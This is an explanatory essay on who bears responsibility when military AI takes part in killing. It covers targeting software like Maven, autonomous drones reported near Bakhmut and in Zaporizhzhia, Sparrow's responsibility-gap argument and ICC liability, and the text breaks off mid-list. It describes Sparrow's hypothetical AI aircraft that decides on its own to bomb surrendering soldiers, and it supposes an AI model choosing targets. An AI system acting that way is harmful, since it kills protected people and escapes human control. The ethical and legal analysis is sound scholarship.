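# Responsibility for Lethal Decisions in War When AI Is Involved, and Whether Legal Compliance Is the Right Question

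## How AI takes part in decisions to kill in war

When armed forces kill, responsibility may lie with the soldier who fires, the commander who gives the order, the state they serve, or perhaps the company that built the weapon. Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates the matter because software now does some or all of the work that comes before a killing. Two kinds of system matter most. Decision-support systems analyse data and propose targets or actions, but leave the formal decision to a person. Autonomous weapon systems, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

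*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support software to the 1970s, when programmers wrote its rules by hand; developers now train it on data. The best-known military example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US armed forces. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). By September 2026 it had more than 100,000, according to a Pentagon official whose conference remarks were reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

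### One target, step by step

Suppose an army wants to destroy a rocket launcher that the enemy has mounted on a truck and hidden near a town. Militaries divide the work in different ways, but somebody or something has to find the launcher, identify it, approve an attack, carry it out and assess the result.

Finding a target used to depend on how many people could watch screens. A satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery. The US military's Maven system merges data feeds (US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024), and computer-vision models search them and put a yellow box around anything that resembles a target, such as a launcher. An autonomous weapon uses its own sensors to search the area where its user sent it. The sensors measure heat, shape, speed or radar signals, for example, and software compares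 the readings with a "target profile", a general description of a type of target.

With Maven, an analyst identifies the launcher by looking at the box and confirming or rejecting the label. The analyst can check the label against other evidence on the same map, such as radar data or intercepted signals. An autonomous weapon identifies a target solely by matching sensor readings to a target profile, and nobody looks at this particular truck.

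The two kinds of system differ most in how a person approves an attack. Maven's software ranks the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can suggest what the enemy intends and how to respond. A person then decides whether to attack a particular launcher at that place and time. The user of an autonomous weapon gives approval much earlier, by activating it. The user does not know then which truck will trigger the strike, or exactly where and when, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*.

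A Maven user orders the strike from the same screen, and a crew carries it out. An autonomous weapon attacks when the match occurs, though a human supervisor can stop most of those now in service. Afterwards the Maven user watches the effects on surveillance video. If an autonomous weapon has no communications link, someone has to go and look at the effects in person.

So far, the software has mainly changed the pace of targeting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that a US Army corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. That comparison somewhat overstates the software's effect, because it sets an exercise against a real invasion. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before. *AI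 Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the system picked out top-priority targets and helped choose weapons.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", though DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the AI systems in use. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour. But CSIS relies partly on Palantir's own documents and demonstrations, and gives no figures for how often analysts accept a wrong label or how long they spend on each label.

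### Where decision support ends and autonomy begins

Specialists often classify weapons by a person's place in the "loop" of decision and action. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the usual scheme. A weapon with a human in the loop, such as a pistol, does nothing until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the machine does some of the work, but a person remains essential and can intervene. The entry's example is a rifle that times its own shot at a target its user has chosen. A weapon with the human out of the loop selects and engages targets by itself. Some weapons are harder to classify. The entry counts a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its sector as autonomous because it both selects and engages targets, although its off switch might suggest that a human is on the loop.

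Whether a weapon is autonomous has little to do with how sophisticated it is. By the ICRC's definition, a landmine is a rudimentary autonomous weapon because the victim's step triggers it, whereas a drone that uses AI to steer itself towards a target chosen by its pilot is not autonomous. Maven is not autonomous in this sense either, however much of the analysis its models perform. Navies and armies have for years used autonomous defences that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a crew could react. Most such weapons attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians. The ICRC worries that militaries are loosening these limits on where they use the weapons and what they target.

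Wood and colleagues argue that, because the systems differ so much, an objection to one will not always hold for another. For instance, the objection that no human chose the target applies to the sentry gun. A critic of Maven has to show instead that the human who chose the target did so badly or only in name.

### The law on how to fight and the law on when

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties to a war fight, regardless of who started it or why. Three of its duties come up in nearly every argument about military AI.

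- **Distinction.** Attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A commander may strike the rocket launcher, but not a truck of the same shape in which a family is fleeing.
- **Proportionality.** An attack is unlawful if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Destroying one launcher that has run out of rockets would not justify bringing down the crowded apartment block next to it.
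- **Precautions in attack.** Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, to keep civilian harm to a minimum, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If a school bus pulls up beside the launcher, a crew that can wait must wait.

Distinction also protects enemy fighters who are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight because they have surrendered or are wounded or sick.

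With a decision-support system, a person can apply these duties to one target at a time. With an autonomous weapon, the commander must make the whole assessment when activating it. In the ICRC's reading, the commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, whatever triggers it. This is manageable if the target profile is the sonar signature of an enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match. It is much harder if the targets are ordinary trucks taken over by soldiers, because a truck is a military objective only while it is in military use.

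Lawful targets are even harder to identify when they are people. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to raise it to fire may look alike to a sensor, and a lawful target can become a protected person within seconds. The ICRC concludes that states should ban autonomous weapons that attack people, and any whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand and predict.

The ICRC considers an attack to begin when a person activates the weapon, which places all the duties on that person, but it acknowledges that others define the start differently. States also disagree about whether new rules are necessary. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a growing group that wants a treaty and another that considers existing law sufficient, with the United States, China and Russia tending to resist binding rules.

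The law on the resort to force (*jus ad bellum*), not the three duties, determines whether a state was entitled to go to war. It is separate from IHL (*jus in bello*), and its main rules are in the UN Charter. Article 2(4) prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack, and the Security Council can authorise force. *Jus ad bellum* also has its own proportionality test, which applies to the scale of a state's whole response rather than to a single strike.

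Lawyers deliberately keep the two bodies of law separate. If IHL protected only the side with the just cause, each side would claim the just cause and treat the other as unprotected. Because the two are separate, a government can start an illegal war and fight every battle lawfully, and a country defending itself can still commit war crimes.

### The drone swarm near Bakhmut

In June 2026 *New Scientist* reported an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, of drones that had killed soldiers without anyone choosing the targets. He gave the account at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy in London. By his account, a Ukrainian military unit sent ten quadcopters towards Russian lines near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. They flew three to five kilometres on their own, according to Glavnoe.in.ua's *No operator and no communication*, and then switched to what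 Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which an onboard AI model searched a set zone and attacked what it found.

*Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*, from Tom's Hardware, repeats the remark "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. Niles's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that piloted drones later found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Kokhanovskyy described the mission as a test that nobody took further.

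This account rests on the word of one man, Kokhanovskyy, who was not there according to Glavnoe.in.ua, though Tom's Hardware presented it as established. Reports also disagree about whose drones they were. Niles calls them Kokhanovskyy's own aircraft, while PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* says the manufacturer's present company took no part. No footage is public. The Ukrainian military did not answer the magazine's questions, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test, which would be hard to reconcile with its own ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy has a stake in the story, since he wants that ban changed and is building a 64-drone autonomous interception battery, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026).

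The international lawyer Aurel Sari, in *Autonomous Lethal Drones / Autonóm, halálos drónok*, finds the story odd for other reasons too, since testing a weapon without collecting data on its performance makes little sense, and the developers could have tested the navigation and targeting without live explosives.

Sari also applies the law to the facts as reported. If the operators had made sure that no civilians were in the zone, they had distinguished soldiers from civilians before launch, and the drones did not need to. But the operators could not have known whether a soldier in the zone would be wounded or trying to surrender by the time a drone arrived. Sari argues that unless the drones could recognise this, the attack breached the duty to verify targets and may also have breached the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. Without video, nobody can now establish what the two soldiers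 were doing when they died.

Press reports called the swarm the first case of its kind, which is doubtful. Ukraine claimed as early as 2023 that it was using autonomous drones to hit Russian targets without human oversight, according to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium*, and mines have killed people without a human choosing the victim for far longer. There is also physical evidence of autonomous killing that does not depend on Kokhanovskyy's story. Katola (2026) reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that a Russian drone that selected its own target killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and left behind readable object-recognition code.

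### Two questions to ask about such systems

Most official work on military AI asks whether armed forces can use a given system lawfully. Government lawyers consider this question in weapons reviews, the legal checks that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. Diplomats debate it at the United Nations. The political theorist Elke Schwarz contrasts it with the question of whether adopting the system makes a more violent future likely.

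IHL does not answer Schwarz's question, because its tests apply to a weapon in its expected use or to a particular attack. The law on the resort to force comes closer, since it deals with whether there should be a war at all. But it applies to a state's decision to use force, which may come years after the state has bought the software and reorganised its targeting staff around it.

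## What responsibility means and whether AI leaves nobody to bear it

People expect somebody to answer for what a weapon does, whether they are asking if it is lawful or if it will make the future more violent. Some philosophers argue that when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, there may be nobody who can answer for it. People disagree about this partly because a person can be "responsible" in one sense of the word and not in another.

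### Four meanings of "responsible"

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a sea captain who got drunk every night of his last voyage and lost his ship. Hart used "responsible" in four main senses in the story.

The captain insisted that the winter storms were responsible for the wreck. This is causal responsibility, which both storms and people can have. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. This role responsibility came with the job, so he had it before anything went wrong. The courts found him responsible for the deaths, so he had to face punishment and pay compensation. Hart called this liability responsibility. It also has a moral version, in which the captain deserves blame whatever a court decides. There were rumours that he was insane, but doctors judged him responsible for his actions, meaning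 that he could understand and control what he was doing. Without this capacity responsibility, blaming him would have been unfair.

If an autonomous weapon searching for a rocket launcher hits a family's truck instead, the weapon is causally responsible for the deaths. The officer who activated it had role responsibility for using it properly. It is harder to say whether the officer is also legally or morally liable, which depends partly on what the officer could have known and controlled.

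Blame concerns the past, whereas forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring about or prevent something in the future, such as the captain's duty to stay sober. A commander has such duties long before any launch, for instance to find out what a weapon tends to mistake for a target. People who neglect such a duty usually deserve blame for what follows. But after a disaster that nobody could have foreseen, a government may have a duty to prevent another even though nobody deserves blame.

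*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a May 2026 book chapter by Filler, also distinguishes traceability from accountability. Traceability is the technical ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, using its logs and records of its data. Accountability is the duty of a person or institution to answer for what happened and bear the consequences.

Responsibility for an attack is separate from the ability to reconstruct it. Without video, nobody can reconstruct the reported drone attack near Bakhmut, but the unit behind it is no less responsible. A targeting system might log, to the second, every label that an analyst confirmed, and the army might still never ask anyone about a wrong one.

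Filler argues that AI can make accountability easier, because software can record which information it processed and which options it rejected. People under fire cannot do this reliably. The records help only if the builders set up the system to keep them and somebody with authority reads them.

### Why machines do not count as moral agents

A moral agent, whether good or bad, is someone or something that can have duties and deserve blame. Toni Erskine, a scholar of international relations, holds that a moral agent must be able to deliberate, understand its actions and their probable outcomes, evaluate its own reasons, and act accordingly. Very young children lack these abilities, so people do not blame them as they would an adult, although they are no less human.

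Erskine considers autonomy the main obstacle to machines being moral agents, but uses the word in a stronger sense than military engineers do. The Phalanx, a naval defence system, can search for, track and destroy a target unaided, but it responds to its radar by rules that people wrote, and it cannot evaluate those rules. Erskine's criterion is reflexive autonomy, which would require a machine to evaluate and revise the code and algorithms its makers gave it, for its own reasons, and to be able to choose otherwise. Until a machine can do this, its plans are those of the people who design, program and operate it. Erskine concludes that no existing machine is a moral agent.

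A machine would not have to resemble a human being to qualify. Erskine argues that an organisation can be a moral agent if it has a lasting identity of its own, sees itself as a unit, and has procedures for making decisions and carrying them out. Most states and transnational companies pass. A loose "coalition of the willing" does not, because it cannot decide anything as a body, so responsibility falls on its members. Erskine compares people and organisations with a machine that met the criterion:

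| | Adult human being | State, company or other organisation | Machine with reflexive autonomy (none exists) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it consists of | A living body | People, rules, procedures and a shared culture | Silicon and software |
| How it decides | With emotion, limited knowledge and imperfect reasoning | By procedures that can commit it to a course its members oppose | By algorithms that it can reject or rewrite |
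| Whether others owe it moral concern for its own sake | Yes | No, though they owe it to the members | No |
| Whom punishment hurts | The person | Often members, who may have done nothing wrong | Nobody directly, though people who rely on the machine may suffer |
| What might restrain it in war | Empathy, social expectations and the hope that the enemy will show restraint too | The norms and expectations of the society around it | Perhaps very little, since it feels no pain and has no social role |

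Erskine leaves open the possibility that future systems will meet the criterion, but it is not obvious what would count. Software that edits its own code already revises its algorithms in one sense, but it is hard to tell whether its reasons are its own or its makers trained them into it. People also get many of their reasons from their upbringing, so a sceptic has to explain why training disqualifies a machine when upbringing does not disqualify a person.

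A machine that did qualify would not necessarily be a safer weapon, because an agent that is able to choose could choose wrongly. Erskine therefore thinks it is close to incoherent to promise a weapon that is completely autonomous and yet certain to respect the ethics of war.

### Sparrow's argument that nobody can answer

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described what he called a responsibility gap. We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does, because they control it. But a machine that keeps learning during use may behave in ways that neither could have predicted, and Matthias argued that neither then has enough control to deserve the blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* cites Matthias among several authors on the problem and attributes the fullest version of the argument to Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University.

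Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knew that they were surrendering and perhaps calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom to try instead, and argues as follows:

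1. A just war requires that someone can answer, morally and legally, for the deaths in it, above all those of civilians.
2. The programmers cannot answer for this attack unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns from experience can make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot answer for it if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because orders then influence what it does without determining it.
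4. The machine cannot answer for it, because responsibility implies that punishment would be appropriate, and a machine cannot suffer in the way that punishment requires.
5. It is therefore wrong to fight with weapons that typically leave nobody to answer for the people they kill.

Sparrow did not apply this to the autonomous weapons already in service in 2007. He thought they were comparable to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the fire accepts that a shell may land in the wrong place. He was concerned with machines that have more independence than a shell but less than a responsible adult, which he compared to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes decisions that no commander controls, but is too young to bear full blame for them. Sparrow expected military machines to stay in this middle range for the foreseeable future.

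Sparrow argues that if an army simply decided to blame the commander, it would be punishing the commander for something outside their control. He concludes that these weapons are unfair either to the people they might kill or to the commander who takes the blame.

Sparrow also considered the promise that a human will approve every shot. He accepted that human approval avoids the problem for a while, but expected armies to abandon it as battles speed up and enemies attack communication links. He thought a version of the problem would arise even with a human decision, since a fighter pilot may see only icons that software has marked as friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame for trusting it. So the argument also bears on decision-support systems such as Maven.

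### Must someone answer for every death?

Sparrow bases his opening premise partly on respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing enemies, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin", and he believes that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also argues, on practical grounds, that the laws of war govern people's conduct and that courts cannot enforce them if nobody was responsible for an attack.

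But insisting on someone to blame could lead to more deaths. Filler argues that a commander may do wrong by refusing to use AI. If a tightly constrained system would probably spare more civilians than a slower, less discriminating human process, a commander who chooses the human process accepts avoidable deaths for the sake of "moral safety". Sparrow's practical reason would then count against his own premise, because the laws of war exist to protect people. His appeal to respect would still stand, though few parents would choose a more dangerous attack on their town so that someone could be held responsible for it. The objection needs evidence that a particular system harms fewer civilians than the people it replaces, which Filler treats only as a possibility.

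The premise also allows for accidents for which nobody is to blame, since Sparrow condemns only weapons that *typically* have this result. He includes anti-personnel mines among them, because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who steps on them. If an otherwise reliable weapon failed once in many thousands of attacks, for reasons nobody could have foreseen, the failure might count as an accident.

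### Commanders who accept a risk

The best reply to Sparrow about commanders is that they know they are taking a risk. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, gives the example of Captor, a sea mine that the US Navy introduced in the late 1970s and has since retired. When triggered, it released a torpedo that homed in on sound. The Navy claimed that the mine could tell Russian attack submarines from other vessels, but every system has an error rate. No sailor picked the individual target, but the Navy decided where, when and how to lay the mines, and it was responsible for keeping the risk to civilian ships in proportion to the military aim. Schieman concludes that when a weapon has ethical limits, its commander must restrict its use to places and situations where the results should be acceptable.

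Sparrow answers that an autonomous weapon has chosen whom to hit, whereas a stray shell has not. Schieman argues that this difference matters less than it seems, using the scholar Heather Roff's distinction between two senses of "autonomous". The word can describe an agent that governs itself by its own laws, as a free person does, or something with the power or authority to carry out a task. Weapons are autonomous only in the second sense, and responsibility stays with whoever delegated the task to them.

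Erskine's criterion supports Schieman on this point. If a weapon has no reasons of its own, its "choice" of target follows from the instructions and training that people gave it. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also accuses Sparrow of incoherence, and it is hard to describe a machine that decides enough to relieve its commander of blame but too little to bear any itself.

Sparrow uses child soldiers as evidence that such a middle ground exists. They are good evidence that capacity comes in degrees, but they don't show that adults escape responsibility. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. Still, a person can be guilty of sending a child into battle without being guilty of every killing the child commits there, and Sparrow wants someone to be responsible for the killings.

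Human soldiers can be unpredictable too, and Filler points out that their decisions under stress have always been opaque. Armies still hold officers responsible for those decisions. Schieman discusses Steven Green, an American soldier who took part in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl in Iraq and shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had waived Green's criminal record to enlist him. Before the murders, Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and he stayed on duty.

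Schieman argues that Green's superiors deserve blame independently of Green. They would have been negligent even if he had never killed anyone, because they should have known that he could not be trusted to tell fighters from civilians. A commander who sends out a weapon known to be unable to recognise surrender is at fault in much the same way.

However, Green could answer for the murders himself. If a machine takes the soldier's place, the commander's share of the blame remains, but it is unclear who bears the soldier's share. Suppose a commander tests a weapon thoroughly, keeps it away from civilians and observes every restriction, and it still bombs people who are surrendering. The commander has not been negligent. When critics object that it is unfair to blame officers for what their machines do, Schieman answers "so much the worse for fairness", because command has always been a heavy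 burden. That may justify giving commanders a very demanding role, in Hart's sense, and removing them when things go badly. But a careful commander does not deserve moral blame merely because the role is demanding, and Sparrow was asking whom it would be just to blame.

Cases in which nobody bears responsibility may be rare. Filler argues that no one can ethically or legally use a system whose behaviour they cannot reliably understand in the setting where they use it. On this view, a commander is wrong to launch an unpredictable weapon and can foresee what a predictable one might do. Neither point applies when a weapon fails even though careful testing gave good reason for confidence in it. Such failures are probably less common with a missile defence on the open sea than with a weapon that learns and adapts in a crowded town.

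### Sharing responsibility or accepting it in advance

Sparrow examines the programmers and the commander separately, which makes it easier to acquit each of them. In practice, engineers choose the training data, officials buy the weapon, lawyers approve it and an officer decides where to send it. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, describes an accountability gap that arises partly because no single commander can stand in for everyone involved. But people who all contributed to a death may be responsible for it together. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* develops an account of collective moral responsibility and proposes ways to design institutions. It argues that even self-learning weapons, which are unpredictable, may be morally acceptable under some restricted conditions.

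Soldiers have never borne all the responsibility for killing. Schieman recalls the American firebombing of Japanese cities in the Second World War under General Curtis LeMay. Robert McNamara, who helped plan it, later said LeMay thought they would have been prosecuted as war criminals if the United States had lost. Schieman has never heard anyone suggest prosecuting the bombardiers, and wonders what difference robotic bombers would have made. They would have made little difference to LeMay's guilt, since he set the objective and knew what would happen to the people below.

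One danger of sharing responsibility is that each person may feel only a tiny part of it. Erskine replies that one person's share need not shrink when others are responsible too. If two people drown a third by holding him under water, each is guilty of the killing, even though each did only part of the work.

An institution can also be held responsible. A defence ministry still exists after the engineers have changed jobs and the commander has retired. It can explain its reasons to the relatives of the dead, pay them compensation and withdraw the weapon. In Erskine's view, a state can deserve blame in its own right, even though it cannot feel pain. This weakens Sparrow's explanation that a machine cannot be responsible because it cannot suffer. On Erskine's account, a drone cannot be responsible because it cannot reflect on its reasons and revise them.

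Sparrow could reply that a ministry is too remote to give the dead the respect they are due. Relatives may well want a particular person to face them, but they may want this from any army that kills at long range, whether or not it uses AI.

People can also accept responsibility in advance. Filler's example is the captain of a US Navy ship, who answers for a negligent collision that happens while she is asleep in her cabin. Before activating a weapon, an officer could likewise agree to answer for whatever it does. This is consistent with Sparrow's statement that respect requires someone to "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible".

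This would ensure that the relatives knew whom to ask. It would not by itself make the officer guilty, because criminal guilt usually depends on what a defendant knew or intended. Even Filler's captain loses her command because she failed to build a crew that can act responsibly without constant supervision, not simply because she agreed to answer for the ship. An officer who had to sign for a weapon, with no power to test or refuse it, would have committed no such earlier fault and would be little more than a scapegoat.

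### Sparrow's view in 2026

Sparrow has also argued against autonomous weapons on other grounds. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he accepted that the case for calling them "evil in themselves" was weaker than critics had sometimes maintained, but he still thought it strong enough to justify a ban. A response in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), takes his objection to be that using these weapons fails to convey respect for enemy combatants, or even conveys disrespect. It argues that the same is true of weapons already accepted. If so, respect gives no special reason to ban autonomous weapons, though it might give a reason to object to much of modern warfare.

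Sparrow still favours a ban, but he is careful about which weapons he counts as autonomous. *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Jacobin's interview with him, covers the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July. In *Faster, not wiser* (2026), Moffett calls the attack the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians and says the drones were completely beyond their operators' control. By Moffett's account, the drones had learned from training data to attack fuel canisters, some of which were near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near people running for shelter.

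Sparrow doubts that this drone was fully autonomous, because people chose gas cylinders as the target, decided to fire it and picked which petrol station to aim at. He also sees little new in the technology. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon, has long been able to fly around until someone switches on an air-defence radar and then crash into it.

The two accounts are compatible. The operators could not control the drone once it was in flight, but they had already made the choices one would blame them for. Moffett also faults a human choice, the decision to treat all fuel canisters as targets, which he thinks is probably a war crime. So by the standard Sparrow set in 2007, there are people who can be held responsible for the Zaporizhzhia attack.

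In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) cites the same attack and the Bakhmut swarm as evidence that laws governing human decisions do not cover this kind of warfare, and calls for rules that go beyond individual intent. The law may well need such rules, but someone could still be morally to blame even if a court had difficulty convicting anyone.

Sparrow finds some weapons that select targets more troubling than others. He finds it hard to worry much about an anti-tank mine that can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle, but easier to see something wrong if an AI system like Anthropic's Claude chooses the targets. A responsibility gap is also more plausible in the second case, because the people who launch the system may specify a goal and leave it to work out whom to attack.

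### A fact or a duty

The responsibility gap that remains after these objections is fairly small. People who choose the type of target, the area and the moment of launch are responsible for the results they could foresee, and so are the institutions behind them. People who launch a weapon they do not understand are to blame for launching it. The hard case is when everyone took proper care and the weapon still did something unforeseeable that would have been a crime if a soldier had done it.

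Filler attributes any accountability gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". This is partly convincing even in the hard case, because a government that fields weapons capable of such failures has chosen to run the risk. But that choice may have been reasonable if the alternative was likely to kill more people. And someone who is to blame for a bad policy is not necessarily to blame for each death it leads to.

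Elke Schwarz's essay *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026) holds that "responsibility in warfare remains a human affair". This can be a claim about fact or about duty. The factual claim does not follow from the premise that machines cannot be responsible. An earthquake cannot be responsible for the people it kills, and often no person is either. Anyone who says that a person is responsible for a particular strike still has to show who, in which of Hart's senses, and what that person could have known or done.

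If the sentence states a duty, governments and commanders must make sure that someone can answer for each strike. They might have to decide before an attack who is in charge of it, and give up a weapon if nobody could reasonably answer for its behaviour. Filler seems to have both readings in mind, since he calls the responsibilities of command "inalienable" and also urges commanders to reassert them. These claims are compatible because commanders can neglect their duties even if they can't give them away.

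## Who can be held to account under the law

A person can deserve blame for a killing without having committed a crime, and a state can owe compensation for a death even if no individual ever stands trial for it. The law applies different rules to individuals, commanders, states and companies, and requires different proof for a claim against each. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is a useful test case for these rules because nobody was steering it and Ukrainian officials say they could read the data on its computer.

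### The strike on the petrol station

On 6 July a Molniya drone flew at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. A same-day report, RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026), listed two dead and nine wounded.

The fullest account is Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), a New York Times report based on interviews with drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Human operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and it stayed on course by matching landmarks to terrain images stored in its computer. Close to the station, the software selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which its developers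 had trained it to recognise. The drone never reached its target because it failed to get around a building near the station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence that the drone was autonomous. It had a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, inside the drones. The minicomputer from this strike was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine its code and see which kinds of target it covered.

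A missing antenna does not prove much by itself, because some older drones fly to preset coordinates. The code is better evidence, but the published descriptions of it come from the Ukrainian side. Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed computers were its products, but this does not show what they were doing in flight. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

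For a lawyer, the most important fact is who chose the petrol station. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", but according to Kramer and Sparrow, the operators chose the station itself. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia was aiming its test drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres.

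### Intent and knowledge

The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try war crimes committed on Ukrainian territory, even by citizens of Russia, which is not a member. Under Article 30 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, judges can normally convict people only if they acted with intent and knowledge. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it, and they intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Knowledge means being aware of a relevant fact, such as that a building is civilian, or of a result that will normally follow from the conduct.

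Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia. Perhaps nobody did, but a prosecutor might not have to prove that anyone did. Article 8 of the statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilian objects, whether or not the attack succeeds. The prosecutor would need to show that the operators meant to attack the station and knew it was civilian. The route they programmed would be good evidence of their intent.

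Their best defence would be that the station was a military objective, for instance because army vehicles refuelled there. Kramer mentions no such use. If a court accepted the defence, the prosecutor would have to prove a different crime, that of launching an attack knowing it would cause clearly excessive civilian harm. That is much harder to prove, though it would be just as hard if a pilot had flown the drone.

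Autonomy would matter more if the operators had sent the drone to look for army fuel trucks and it had destroyed a family's van. They would not have meant to attack anything civilian, but they might have known that the software sometimes mistook vans for fuel trucks. In the English-speaking legal tradition, recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The continental tradition has a similar concept, *dolus eventualis*, for foreseeing a harmful result and accepting it.

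ICC judges have disagreed about whether *dolus eventualis*, being aware of a risk and accepting it, is enough for a conviction. In 2007 a pre-trial chamber accepted it in the case against Thomas Lubanga. In 2009 another chamber rejected it in the case against the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba and held that the accused must foresee the consequence as virtually certain. The appeal judges in Lubanga's case adopted the same standard in 2014. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was less strict when it convicted General Stanislav Galić in 2003 over the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo, because its standard for attacks on civilians included recklessness.

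Known error rates make the ICC's standard awkward to apply, because a criminal charge usually concerns a particular attack. If a unit launches hundreds of drones that mistake one van in twenty for an army truck, it is virtually certain that some will hit civilians, but not that any particular drone will.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to adapt the rules for accessories to cover people who knowingly deploy an AI system despite foreseeable risks. They propose to treat the system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and those people as its accessories. Their model is the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted in 2014 for his part in an attack on the village of Bogoro. Katanga did not carry out the killings himself, but he supplied weapons and other support to the group that did. Scharf and Bazzy write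 about decision-support systems, but their argument could extend to autonomous weapons.

The comparison has a weakness, because Katanga was guilty on the basis that he knew what a group of people intended to do, and software has no intentions for an accessory to know about. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI lacks agency and intent. But the rule they cite may fit Zaporizhzhia without treating the drone as if it had intentions. If engineers trained the software to find propane tanks while knowing that a military unit planned to attack civilian petrol stations, they knowingly contributed to a crime planned by people.

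Other lawyers would go further and convict people without proof of a guilty mind. Scharf and Bazzy discuss one such proposal, by Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake, which relies on a doctrine from the Yugoslavia tribunal that makes members of a joint criminal plan liable for foreseeable crimes by other members. Scharf and Bazzy object that this doctrine still requires fault, because the crimes must be foreseeable. The Rome Statute does not include the doctrine, the ICC has never applied it, and the tribunal for Khmer Rouge crimes in Cambodia held that customary law in 1975 did not recognise it. Scharf and Bazzy are right that it would be a weak basis for convicting an operator who had no reason to expect the harm.

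### Commanders and "digital subordinates"

Commanders can be criminally liable for crimes that they did not order. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the prosecutor of a military commander must show that:

- the accused was a commander, or effectively acted as one, and had effective control over the forces concerned
- those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction
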